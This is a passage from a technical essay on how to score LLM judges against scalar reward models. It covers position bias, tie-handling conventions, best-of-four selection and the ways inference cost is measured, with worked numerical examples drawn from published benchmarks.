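If b is 0.8 and A is clearly better, with d = 2, the probability of choosing A is 0.94 in one order and 0.77 in the other, so the judge favours A both times. If the responses are close, with d = 0.3, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.38, so the judge favours A in only one order. The verdict flips when the position effect is larger than the preference. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have used order terms like b since the 1970s. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) fitted a fuller version of the model to the verdict probabilities of whole panels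 of judges.

The measurements mostly fit this account. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found a median flip rate of 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, where the incorrect responses contain subtle errors. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 to 38.0 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had flip rates on JudgeBench that were 0.58 times those on MT-Bench. This is probably because how close two responses seem depends on the judge. A model that can solve the underlying problem can easily judge a JudgeBench pair, whereas two MT-Bench responses may differ only in taste.

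### Order effects and random variation

A judge's verdict can also change between two identical calls, because models usually sample their text at random. Suppose a judge chooses response A with probability 0.7, whichever response is shown first. It has no position bias, but a call in one order and a call in the other will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. A swap test alone would count all of these disagreements as position bias.

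To measure random variation, evaluators can repeat some calls without swapping the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small open-weight judges set to choose the most probable token at every step. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so random variation cannot explain those flips.

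A judge can be highly repeatable and still have position bias, since one that always named the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' test, also had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 questions to two OpenAI models 50 times and found that 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. At temperature 0, which removes deliberate sampling, the rate fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. However, Yagubyan also shuffled the responses between calls, so these figures combine random variation with order effects. Yagubyan also found that GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of the 29 questions, but GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, so a preference for its own writing could explain the result.

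Majority voting reduces random variation but does little to reduce position bias, because votes sampled with the responses in the same order mostly share the same bias. When Jwa and colleagues took the majority of five sampled verdicts from GPT-4.1, its consistency between orders rose only from 80.1 to 81.0 per cent.

### Four scoring rules

Under the rule that needs the least compute, the program puts the two responses in each pair in random order, calls the judge once and gives a point for a correct verdict. Shuffling is essential because RewardBench's data put the better response first in every pair, so without it a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score.

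A second rule is to run the judge in both orders and average the two accuracies. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the generative judges in a mixed ranking of legal evaluators. Both-orders accuracy is stricter because it gives credit only if the judge is right in both runs.

JudgeBench's rule differs from both-orders accuracy only when the judge can declare a tie. The judge earns the point for two correct verdicts or for one correct verdict and one tie. A flip, or a tie in both orders, counts as wrong. If a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, and right once and tied once on another 8, it scores 68 under JudgeBench's rule and 60 under both-orders accuracy.

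A hypothetical example with 100 pairs shows how the choice affects a ranking. A judge that never declares a tie is right in both orders on 70 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and right in only one order on the other 20. A scalar model gets 78 of the same pairs right.

| Scoring rule | Judge | Scalar model | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 80% on average | 78% | Judge |
| Average of two orders | 80% | 78% | Judge |
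| Both orders right | 70% | 78% | Scalar model |
| JudgeBench's rule | 70% | 78% | Scalar model |

When there are no ties, the averaged score exceeds both-orders accuracy by half the flip rate. GPT-4.1's results with the fixed prompt in Jwa and colleagues' test fit this pattern. Its both-orders accuracy was 52.9 per cent and it flipped on 19.9 per cent of pairs, which gives an average of 62.9 per cent, the same as its accuracy on one random order.

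With a single random order, 80 per cent is only the judge's expected score. If its verdicts are otherwise stable, the number of the 20 flipped pairs it gets right depends on the shuffle, and in about 13 per cent of shuffles it would get 7 or fewer and fall below the scalar model. On a test of 2,000 pairs with the same proportions, the standard deviation due to shuffling is only half a percentage point. A fixed order is much worse, because if all 20 flips favour the first position, the judge scores 90 per cent when the correct response always comes first and 70 per cent when it always comes second.

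The rule has a similar effect on real results. In JudgeBench's 2024 tables, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter generative judge scored 53.4 per cent, well behind the 62.3 per cent scored by the company's scalar model of the same size. But the judge flipped on 18.9 per cent of pairs and never declared a tie, so its average over the two orders was 62.9 per cent. If ranked by that average, it would have placed just ahead of the scalar model.

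LEGALREWARDBENCH shows the opposite case. Its best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked sixteenth with 78.1 per cent, while the judges' scores were averaged over both orders. If every judge had flipped on 9 per cent of pairs, the median that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, counting a pair as correct only when the judge was right in both orders would have lowered each judge's score by 4.5 points and moved the scalar model up to fifth. The judges' actual flip rates surely differ, but ordinary rates would be enough to change the ranking.

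Some tables use different rules for answer order in different columns. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier practice in using one random order for RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, and both orders for JudgeBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 54.7 on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations and 32.3 on JudgeBench, but a judge that guessed independently in each call would score 50 on the first and 25 on the second. An average of such columns would therefore have no clear meaning.

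### Whether to penalise flips

The argument for the strict rule is that it measures dependability. The example judge is right in both orders on only 70 pairs, and someone who calls it once per pair cannot tell which verdicts would change if the order were reversed. Flips also tend to occur on pairs that are hard for the judge. In Shaik and colleagues' test, the judges' verdicts with A first were right on 60 to 69 per cent of the stable pairs and 47 to 51 per cent of the flipped pairs. The averaged score still gives the judge half a point for each flipped pair, about what it would get by guessing.

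But a scalar model also receives credit for correct guesses. Suppose a judge can recognise the better response on 60 of 100 pairs and guesses independently at random in each call on the other 40. On average, it will be right twice on 10 of those 40 pairs, wrong twice on 10, and flip on 20, which matches the results in the example. A scalar model that recognised the better response on the same 60 pairs and scored the rest arbitrarily would be right on 20 of the other 40. The two evaluators have the same ability, but the strict rule gives the judge 70 per cent and the scalar model 80. By the same reasoning, the scalar model that scored 78 recognised the better response on only 56 pairs.

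The difference comes from the guessing rates. A scalar model that guesses scores 50 per cent under every rule because it guesses only once per pair. Under the strict rule, a judge that guesses independently in each call scores 25, and one that always names the first response scores zero. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9 per cent with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, but under their rule it is about twice what a coin-tossing judge would get. Four of their five scalar models scored exactly 50.0 on the coding pairs, which really is chance level for a scalar model. (These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with about 96 per cent of JudgeBench's labels, with ties excluded.)

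For a mixed leaderboard, the average over two orders is the better basis for ranking because it gives both kinds of evaluator the same guessing rate. Both-orders accuracy and the flip rate belong in the columns beside it, where readers who need stable verdicts can find them. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the judge's instructions and sampling settings on separate data.
2. Run every pair in both orders and record which response the judge prefers, not which position.
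3. Repeat about 100 pairs in the same order to measure random variation.
4. Count the pairs on which the judge is right twice, wrong twice, flips or declares a tie.
5. Rank by the average and publish the counts.

A user who makes two calls per pair can combine them into a single verdict. In the log-odds model above, the average of d + b and d − b is d, so the effect of position cancels. For the close pair, the log-odds of 1.1 and −0.5 average to 0.3, a slight preference for A. Like a scalar model, this combined judge cannot flip, so all four rules would give it the same score. But it needs access to the verdict probabilities and costs twice as much to run. A leaderboard should list it as a separate entry, since its score does not apply to someone who makes one call.

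### Ratings and choices among four

A pointwise judge rates each response in a separate call, so the order of the responses cannot affect its ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right on 58.4 per cent of pairs in one order and 58.2 per cent in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 43.9 per cent, and its verdict changed with the order on 28.7 per cent. The pointwise version was right on 53.8 per cent of pairs and gave both responses the same rating on 9.4 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule here too, with the pairwise judge ahead on average accuracy across the two orders and the pointwise judge ahead when a judge must be right in both.

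Even when a judge rates each response separately, its ratings can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, like options in a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on a five-point scale, rearranging the options so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five about equally often.

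Both responses are rated against the same list of options, so this bias does not favour the response submitted first, but it can still change the winner by shifting the ratings unevenly. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the order of the options changed the top-rated response on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduced the problem. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

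Position bias also affects choices among four responses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four responses in RewardBench 2 before the judge picks one, so that the correct response is not always in a favoured position. Shuffling spreads the bias across the test but does not remove it from individual verdicts. In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), where judges selected among translations of puns, the order of the candidates still influenced the choice after randomisation.

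Suppose a judge recognises the best of four responses on 70 per cent of prompts and otherwise picks the first one. With random shuffling it scores 77.5 per cent on average, because the correct response comes first on a quarter of the remaining prompts. The organisers can detect these lucky picks by rotating the list so that each response occupies each position once. The judge is right in all four rotations on only 70 per cent of prompts. Requiring a correct answer in every rotation would be even harsher here than on pairs, since a judge that guessed independently each time would pass on 0.4 per cent of prompts, against 25 per cent for a guessing scalar model. Rotation also leaves some order effects untested, because it covers only four of the 24 possible orders.

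### Length and style

A scalar model is unaffected by response order, but it can still have other superficial preferences, such as for length. For example, if a model's score is a measure of quality plus 0.01 for every token, a response with a quality of 2.0 and 100 tokens scores 3.0, while a worse one with a quality of 1.5 and 300 tokens scores 4.5. The worse response scores higher in both orders, so a swap test would not detect the length bias. A judge that always chose the longer response would also pass the test.

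The effect of a length preference on a score depends on the benchmark. In LEGALREWARDBENCH, the preferred responses are about a third longer on average than the rejected ones, so an evaluator that favours length can gain points. JudgeBench's correct and incorrect responses average 562 and 561 tokens, so favouring length would help little there. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions and tested no scalar models. RM-Bench tests style more directly by providing correct and incorrect responses in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions. An organiser can check whether an evaluator still prefers a short correct answer to a long, neatly formatted wrong one.

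## Scoring ties

A judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 often gives two responses to the same prompt the same rating, which leaves the pair without a winner. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties. Leaderboard organisers must decide how to score ties, and their decision affects judges far more than scalar models.

A scalar model ties two responses only if it gives them exactly the same score. Some of the clearest measurements of how often this happens come from machine translation, where automatic metrics score translations much as reward models score responses. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) counted how often a metric gave equal scores to two German translations of an English sentence. Metric-X and COMET-22, which output unrounded numbers, tied on 0.7 and 1.3 per cent of pairs respectively. GPT-4, prompted to rate each translation, tied on 69.6 per cent. Scalar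 models can tie more often at low numerical precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 9.01 and 9.02 both round to 9.

A judge's tie rate depends on how it spreads its ratings. Suppose it rates 10 per cent of responses 6, 30 per cent 7, 40 per cent 8 and 20 per cent 9. Two responses picked at random then tie with probability 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 30 per cent. Two responses to the same prompt tie more often because they tend to be more alike.

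### Where ties come from

Some ties occur only because the scale is coarse. A judge may slightly favour one response but give both a 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges' written ratings on RewardBench with their expected ratings, which average the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. GPT-4o's written ratings on a nine-point scale tied on 17 per cent of pairs. On those pairs, the expected rating favoured the better response 72 per cent of the time, so the probabilities contained useful information that the written ratings left out.

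A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties, because a judge may still use only a few of the available ratings. When the scale went from nine points to 99, Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell from 35 to 24 per cent, but GPT-4o's rose from 17 to 20 per cent.

The judge can also declare a tie itself if the instructions allow that answer. The wording of the instructions strongly affects how often it does, as Mistral-7B's results in the previous section showed. Some evaluation programs also record a tie when the judge's preference changes with the order of the responses, so the tie rate partly reflects position bias.

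A judge that can declare ties may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found contradictions of this kind or preference cycles in 15.2 per cent of the sets of responses that Llama-3.1-70B compared, and traced most of them to ties. Adding up the judge's verdict probabilities from both orders reduced the share to 4.4 per cent. Contradictions involving ties aren't necessarily errors, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

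Finally, two responses may be equally good. "Red" and "green" are equally correct answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, and an evaluator that strongly prefers one of them is making a mistake. Most reward model benchmarks have no such pairs, because they label one response in every item as better. On those benchmarks, a tie means the evaluator missed a difference, unless the label is wrong.

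### Conventions for tied pairs

Let t be the tie rate and p the accuracy on the untied pairs. If each tie earns half a point, the judge's accuracy is

$$A = (1-t)\,p + \frac{t}{2}.$$

RewardBench gives a judge half credit when it rates both responses equally. Breaking each tie at random gives the same accuracy on average. Counting ties as errors gives a lower score, and excluding tied pairs measures accuracy only on the pairs where the judge preferred one response. An organiser can also make the judge choose, either by comparing its expected ratings for the two responses or by showing it both and asking for a winner.

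Wang, Zhang and Choi's results show how much it matters how ties are scored. With no written reasoning and half credit for ties, GPT-4o scored 84.0 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.2. Rearranging the formula gives GPT-4o's accuracy on untied pairs as (0.84 − 0.085) / 0.83, or about 91 per cent. The figures that count ties as errors or exclude them come from the same calculation and are approximate.

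| Convention | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tie counts as an error | 76% | 55% |
| Half credit | 84% | 72% |
| Random tie-break | 84% on average | 72% on average |
| Tied pairs excluded | 91% | 84% |
| Expected ratings compared | 88% | 79% |
| Forced choice between the two responses | 90% | 59% |

A scalar model with 80 per cent accuracy and no ties would rank above both judges if ties counted as errors, below both if the organisers excluded ties, and between them under the other four conventions.

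The methods in the last two rows use information that the written ratings do not contain. Forced choice helped GPT-4o but lowered Llama's score by 13 points, so it is not a neutral way to remove ties. Comparing expected ratings helped both judges, but it helped less when the judge reasoned first, because reasoning concentrates the probability on one rating. Llama gained 7.1 points from this method without reasoning and 3.1 points with it. Reasoning verifiers may therefore gain less from it than prompted judges that answer immediately.

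Developers can easily exploit some conventions for scoring ties. If ties count as errors, a developer can add a tiny random number to every rating and gain t/2 on average (about 17 points for Llama) without improving the judge. If tied pairs are left out, a judge that ties on every hard pair gets a higher score. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated a similar trick with a correlation measure that skipped any sentence whose translations all had the same score. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, the metric became less informative, but its measured correlation rose considerably.

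Neither trick works under half credit, because a guess scores half a point on average whether the judge or the program makes it. Half credit does reward a judge for choosing whenever it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but someone who has to pick a response would want that too. A squared-error score gives a penalty of 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong one and 0.25 for a tie, so choosing lowers the expected penalty only when the judge is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. By that standard, GPT-4o should have left its ties unbroken, because the expected rating was right on only 72 per cent of them.

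Breaking ties at random gives the same expected score as half credit but adds noise. With a tie rate of 35 per cent on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point, which can reorder close entries. For a mixed leaderboard, half credit is the best basis for ranking, with the tie rate and the accuracy on untied pairs in separate columns. However, half credit measures performance in selection and does not capture the effect of ties in training, where equal rewards give the policy no signal to favour either response.

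### Partial credit among four responses

When a judge rates RewardBench 2's four responses separately, it earns 1 point if the correct response alone has the highest rating, 0.5 if that response ties for first with one other, 0.33 if it ties with two and 0.25 if all four tie. These scores equal the average score from picking at random among the top-rated responses, so they extend the half credit for a tied pair to longer lists.

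Ties below the top score do not affect a judge's credit. If the correct response gets an 8 and the other three all get a 5, half of the six pairs are tied, but the judge still earns the full point. A judge's pairwise tie rate therefore does not determine how much credit it loses here.

Partial credit is rare overall. In a Stanford collection of item-level results on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, which covers 188 models, about 2 per cent of entries are fractions. The rate probably varies widely between models, since neither scalar models nor judges that name the best of four responses have many ties.

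### RewardBench 2's Ties domain

Each prompt in the Ties domain has several correct answers. Ai2 describes the score as a weighted combination of two tests. The first asks whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The second compares the gap between the two groups with the spread among the correct answers. If c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and w_max is the highest score among the wrong ones, the tests can be written as

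$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}.$$

An evaluator can pass the first test and fail the second. Malik and colleagues added the second because a large spread in scores among correct answers could teach a policy to favour one of them, making its responses less varied. In their view, the stronger incentive should be to avoid wrong answers.

Adding a constant to every score changes neither gap in the margin test, and doubling every score doubles both, so the result stays the same. It is therefore reasonable to apply the test to scalar models with very different score ranges, although a bounded scale can change the result. In this invented example, a scalar model scores five answers to the rainbow question, and the last column maps the same scores to the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula.

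| Answer | Original score | Squeezed score |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 4.1 | 0.984 |
| Green (correct) | 3.6 | 0.973 |
| Indigo (correct) | 2.9 | 0.948 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.2 | 0.900 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.7 | 0.048 |
| Spread among correct answers | 1.2 | 0.036 |
| Margin test | Fails | Passes |

The order of the answers is the same in both columns, but only the squeezed scores pass, because squeezing pushes the high scores together.

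Ratings from 1 to 10 have a similar ceiling. If a judge gives every correct answer a 10, the spread is zero, so the judge passes even if the best wrong answer gets a 9. The judge loses points in other domains because its scale is coarse, but here the coarse scale helps it. Rounding can also hurt it. If one correct answer gets a 9 and the rest get a 10, the spread is 1, and the best wrong answer must get a 7 or lower for the judge to pass. The margin test is therefore not quite the same for ratings as for unbounded scores. The first test is fairer to both because it depends only on order.

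Judges do not have a consistent advantage on Ties in the published results. Among the leading models, two judges from Contextual AI had the highest Ties scores, 90.6 and 90.1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, 67.2. Databricks' PGRM scored 88.9, the best result among the models not listed as judges. Ties counts for a sixth of the average, so it affects the overall ranking. Without it, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B would rise from sixth place to third, and the top scalar model's lead over the best judge would grow from 2.0 points to 4.2.

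### Tie calibration in machine translation

Deutsch and colleagues had to deal with far more genuine ties. Expert raters had given equal scores to 53 per cent of the English–German pairs, in most cases because neither translation contained an error. An evaluator that recognises such a pair as equal deserves credit for it. The researchers therefore proposed a form of pairwise accuracy with three possible verdicts:

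$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \text{pairs tied in both the labels and the scores}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

This measure alone would be unfair to metrics with unrounded scores, which almost never produce an exact tie. *Tie calibration* solves the problem by treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε. The program tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Here is how it would work for a scalar model on five invented pairs:

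| Score of A minus score of B | Label | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | A | A | A | A |
| 0.9 | A | A | A | Tie |
| 0.6 | B | A | A | Tie |
| 0.3 | Tie | A | Tie | Tie |
| −0.2 | Tie | B | Tie | Tie |
| Correct verdicts | | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The program would choose 0.5.

The treatment of ties greatly changed how real metrics ranked. Among 18 entries, GPT-4's ratings ranked fifteenth under an older correlation measure that treated ties as errors, first under another that dropped any sentence for which all of a metric's scores were equal, and sixth under the new measure, accuracy with tie calibration. Metric-X ranked first, fourth and first under the same three measures. However, when ties are common, even a metric that never distinguishes between translations can score high on the new measure. An artificial metric that declared every pair a tie scored 53.4 per cent, compared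 with 60.5 per cent for Metric-X, the best real metric.

The thresholds may not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English translation, a threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 that was fitted to the 2021 data did not work well on the 2022 data, possibly because the share of tied labels had risen from 23 to 41 per cent. Deutsch and colleagues therefore fit the threshold on the test data, which they consider fair because every metric gets the same treatment. A threshold also cannot produce a consistent ranking. With ε = 0.5, a response that scores 1.4 ties with responses that score 1.0 and 1.8, but those two do not tie with each other.

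Tie calibration would have no effect on most reward model leaderboards. If every pair has a better response, declaring a tie can never earn credit, so the best tie threshold is zero. A leaderboard could use the method only if it added pairs that people had labelled as equal. Those pairs would test whether scalar models can recognise equal responses, which the usual pairs do not measure.

### Ties in best-of-four selection

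Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of selecting responses with a judge that often gives tied scores. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. Every response had a reference score from 0 to 1. GPT-5 separately rated each response on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program kept the highest-rated response for each prompt, breaking ties at random.

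GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct ratings, and 66.5 per cent of pairs tied, compared with 16.1 per cent for the reference scores. If GPT-5 had used 20 values equally often and rated every response independently, only 5 per cent of pairs would have tied. But most of the variance in its ratings was between prompts, and only 26 per cent was between responses to the same prompt.

This pattern also makes it misleading to judge by the correlation between ratings and reference scores over all responses, a common check. That correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from agreement about which prompts had better responses in general, which doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its ratings and reference scores, the remaining within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

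The study's main outcome is *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random selection that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best pick} - \text{random pick}},$$

where each term is the average reference score of the selected responses. If random picks average 0.70, the best possible picks 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.72, recovery is 20 per cent. GPT-5 achieved 21.0 per cent, and it picked the best response on 31.6 per cent of prompts, where random selection would average 25. On 99 per cent of prompts, at least two responses shared the top rating, so nearly all of the gain must have come from ruling out weaker responses.

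Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 prompts. The half-credit column below applies the formula to the published tie rates and accuracies.

| Judge | Tie rate | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with half credit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
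| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 18.6% |

Excluding ties puts Claude Sonnet 4 first, although GPT-5.2 recovered much more of the possible gain. Counting ties as half credit ranks all five judges in the same order as the share of the possible gain they recovered. Five judges are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports ranking judges with half credit.

### Whether pairwise judging solves the problem

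Landesberg also had GPT-5 directly compare the responses in 7,000 pairs for which its separate ratings were available. GPT-5 could declare a tie, but was instructed to do so only if the responses were truly indistinguishable.

| Method | Tie rate | Accuracy without ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

The accuracy improvement again depends on how ties are scored. It is 6 points if ties are left out, about 20 if they get half credit and 48 if they count as errors. With half credit, around 14 of the 20 points come from fewer ties and the rest from better accuracy on the pairs GPT-5 did decide. The comparison includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raise both methods' scores.

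GPT-5 could distinguish many of the responses that it had rated equally. On 3,662 pairs with tied ratings but different reference scores, it chose a winner 97.9 per cent of the time and was right in 78.5 per cent of those cases.

Coarse scores explain only part of the low recovery. Four of the five judges in the table have tie rates between 55 and 61 per cent, but their recovery ranges from 18.6 to 47.7 per cent. In a simulation that held the judge's noise constant, recovery was 57.6 per cent with continuous scores, 54.9 with 20 levels, 51.1 with ten and 40.8 with five. Using 20 levels therefore lowered recovery by less than 3 points. Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's ratings to 20 levels and recovery did not change, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values.

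Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaker contains information about quality. Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores using response length, which broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average. But accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to which response was better. Averaging five ratings of each response worked better. It cut the share of prompts with a tie for first from 99 to 29 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so most of the missing information was evidently not in the repeated ratings either. Comparing two responses directly probably lets the judge detect differences that it misses when it evaluates them separately.

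That advantage did not carry over to a stricter test of best-of-four selection, in which the judge compared all six pairs for every prompt.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | GPT-5, 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate ratings | 26.2% recovery | 79.8% recovery |
| All six comparisons | 12.3% | 68.6% |
| Four of the six comparisons | 14.5% | 73.2% |

Separate ratings did better than pairwise comparisons for both judges. The samples are small, and four comparisons gave slightly higher recovery than six, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. GPT-5's recovery with separate ratings was far higher here than the 21.0 per cent in the main test, so the results are not directly comparable. An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with 51.3 per cent recovery from pairwise comparisons and 20.7 per cent from ratings, but almost none of those prompts had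 all six comparisons. Pairwise judging clearly reduces ties and improved GPT-5's choices between two responses, but its effect on selection among four has to be tested for each judge.

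## Measuring inference cost

Comparing every pair of responses takes more calls than rating each one separately. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy does not show this difference, or the much larger one between judges and scalar models. A scalar model only processes the response, while a reasoning verifier may generate a thousand tokens before its verdict.

A language model reads its whole input in parallel (*prefill*), then writes its output one token at a time (*decoding*). During decoding, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Servers reduce this waste by decoding many replies together, but each reply still takes as many steps as it has tokens.

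### FLOPs, latency and price

Researchers measure inference cost in three main units. One is *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications that the model performs. The count depends only on the model and the text, so anyone who knows the model's size can reproduce it, but most commercial providers do not publish that size. The count also leaves out the time spent moving data.

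*Latency* is the time from the request to the verdict. It depends partly on the processor, the software and the number of requests running at once. *Price per judgment* is what the user pays, and it is often the only figure available for a commercial model. It includes the provider's margin and can change even when the model does not. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a reseller billed one run of a DeepSeek judge at 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price and another at 1.70 times.

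The ratio of inference cost between generative and scalar-style evaluators can vary enormously with the unit. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects published ratios from about 5 to about 1,100. The lowest compares seconds per thousand samples. The highest compares output tokens and comes from *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose judge can answer with one token where a version of RM-R1 writes about 1,100. But both models also have to process the pair of responses. If the pair is 1,000 tokens long and the models are the same size, RM-R1 does only about twice as much arithmetic.

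### A simple cost formula

For a model with P parameters, a common estimate of the compute is

$$C \approx 2P\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}),$$

where T_in is the number of tokens the model reads and T_out the number it writes. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this form, while some other papers count only the output tokens, which makes a scalar model look almost free.

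This example compares a scalar model and a reasoning verifier with 8 billion parameters each. The prompt has 200 tokens and each of the two responses has 400. The scalar model processes the prompt with each response separately, so it processes 600 tokens twice. The verifier processes the prompt, both responses and 200 tokens of instructions, then generates 1,000 tokens. The example calculates price using the GPT-5.4 mini rates in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), which are $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. It calculates latency by assuming that the hardware processes 12,000 input tokens per second and generates 50 output tokens per second.

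| Cost of judging one pair | Scalar model | Reasoning verifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| FLOPs | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.8 |
| Price | $0.0009 | $0.0054 | 6 |
| Latency | 0.1 seconds | 20.1 seconds | 201 |

The verifier's inference cost is 1.8, 6 or 201 times as high, depending on the unit. The latency figures are realistic, since *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports less than 0.1 seconds per task for its scalar model and more than 10 seconds for generative ones.

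The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. This computation grows with the square of the text's length. If the verifier has the dimensions of a typical 8-billion-parameter model, including it would add about 4 per cent to the verifier's total in this example but more than 25 per cent for a text of 16,000 tokens, so the fuller formula is worth using for long reasoning traces.

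### A 76-fold difference in compute

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute needed to check solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model used an average of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem to write 32 solutions. Scoring all 32 with a scalar model took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Checking each of them once with Heimdall, a reasoning verifier, took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 76 times as much as scoring them and more than writing them.

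However, the scalar model has 1.5 billion parameters and Heimdall has 32 billion. Since compute is roughly proportional to size, the difference in parameters accounts for a factor of about 21. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes mainly from the text that Heimdall writes. If the scalar model had also had 32 billion parameters, Heimdall would have used only about 3.6 times as much compute, so the 76-fold difference between these two systems is weak evidence about scalar models and verifiers in general.

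The models differed far more in latency than in FLOPs. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the scalar model scored the 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check each of them twice. Heimdall took about 2,060 times as long while using about 152 times as many FLOPs.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

An evaluator that uses less compute leaves more for generating solutions, so a fair test fixes the total compute used for generating and checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. Their baseline was *self-consistency*, which samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer, without an evaluator. The same language model wrote the solutions and, after fine-tuning, checked them, so differences in model size could not distort the comparison.

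If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

in units of one solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2. With 32 checks per solution, it matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions, which looks efficient until the checks enter the bill. Each solution then costs 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units.

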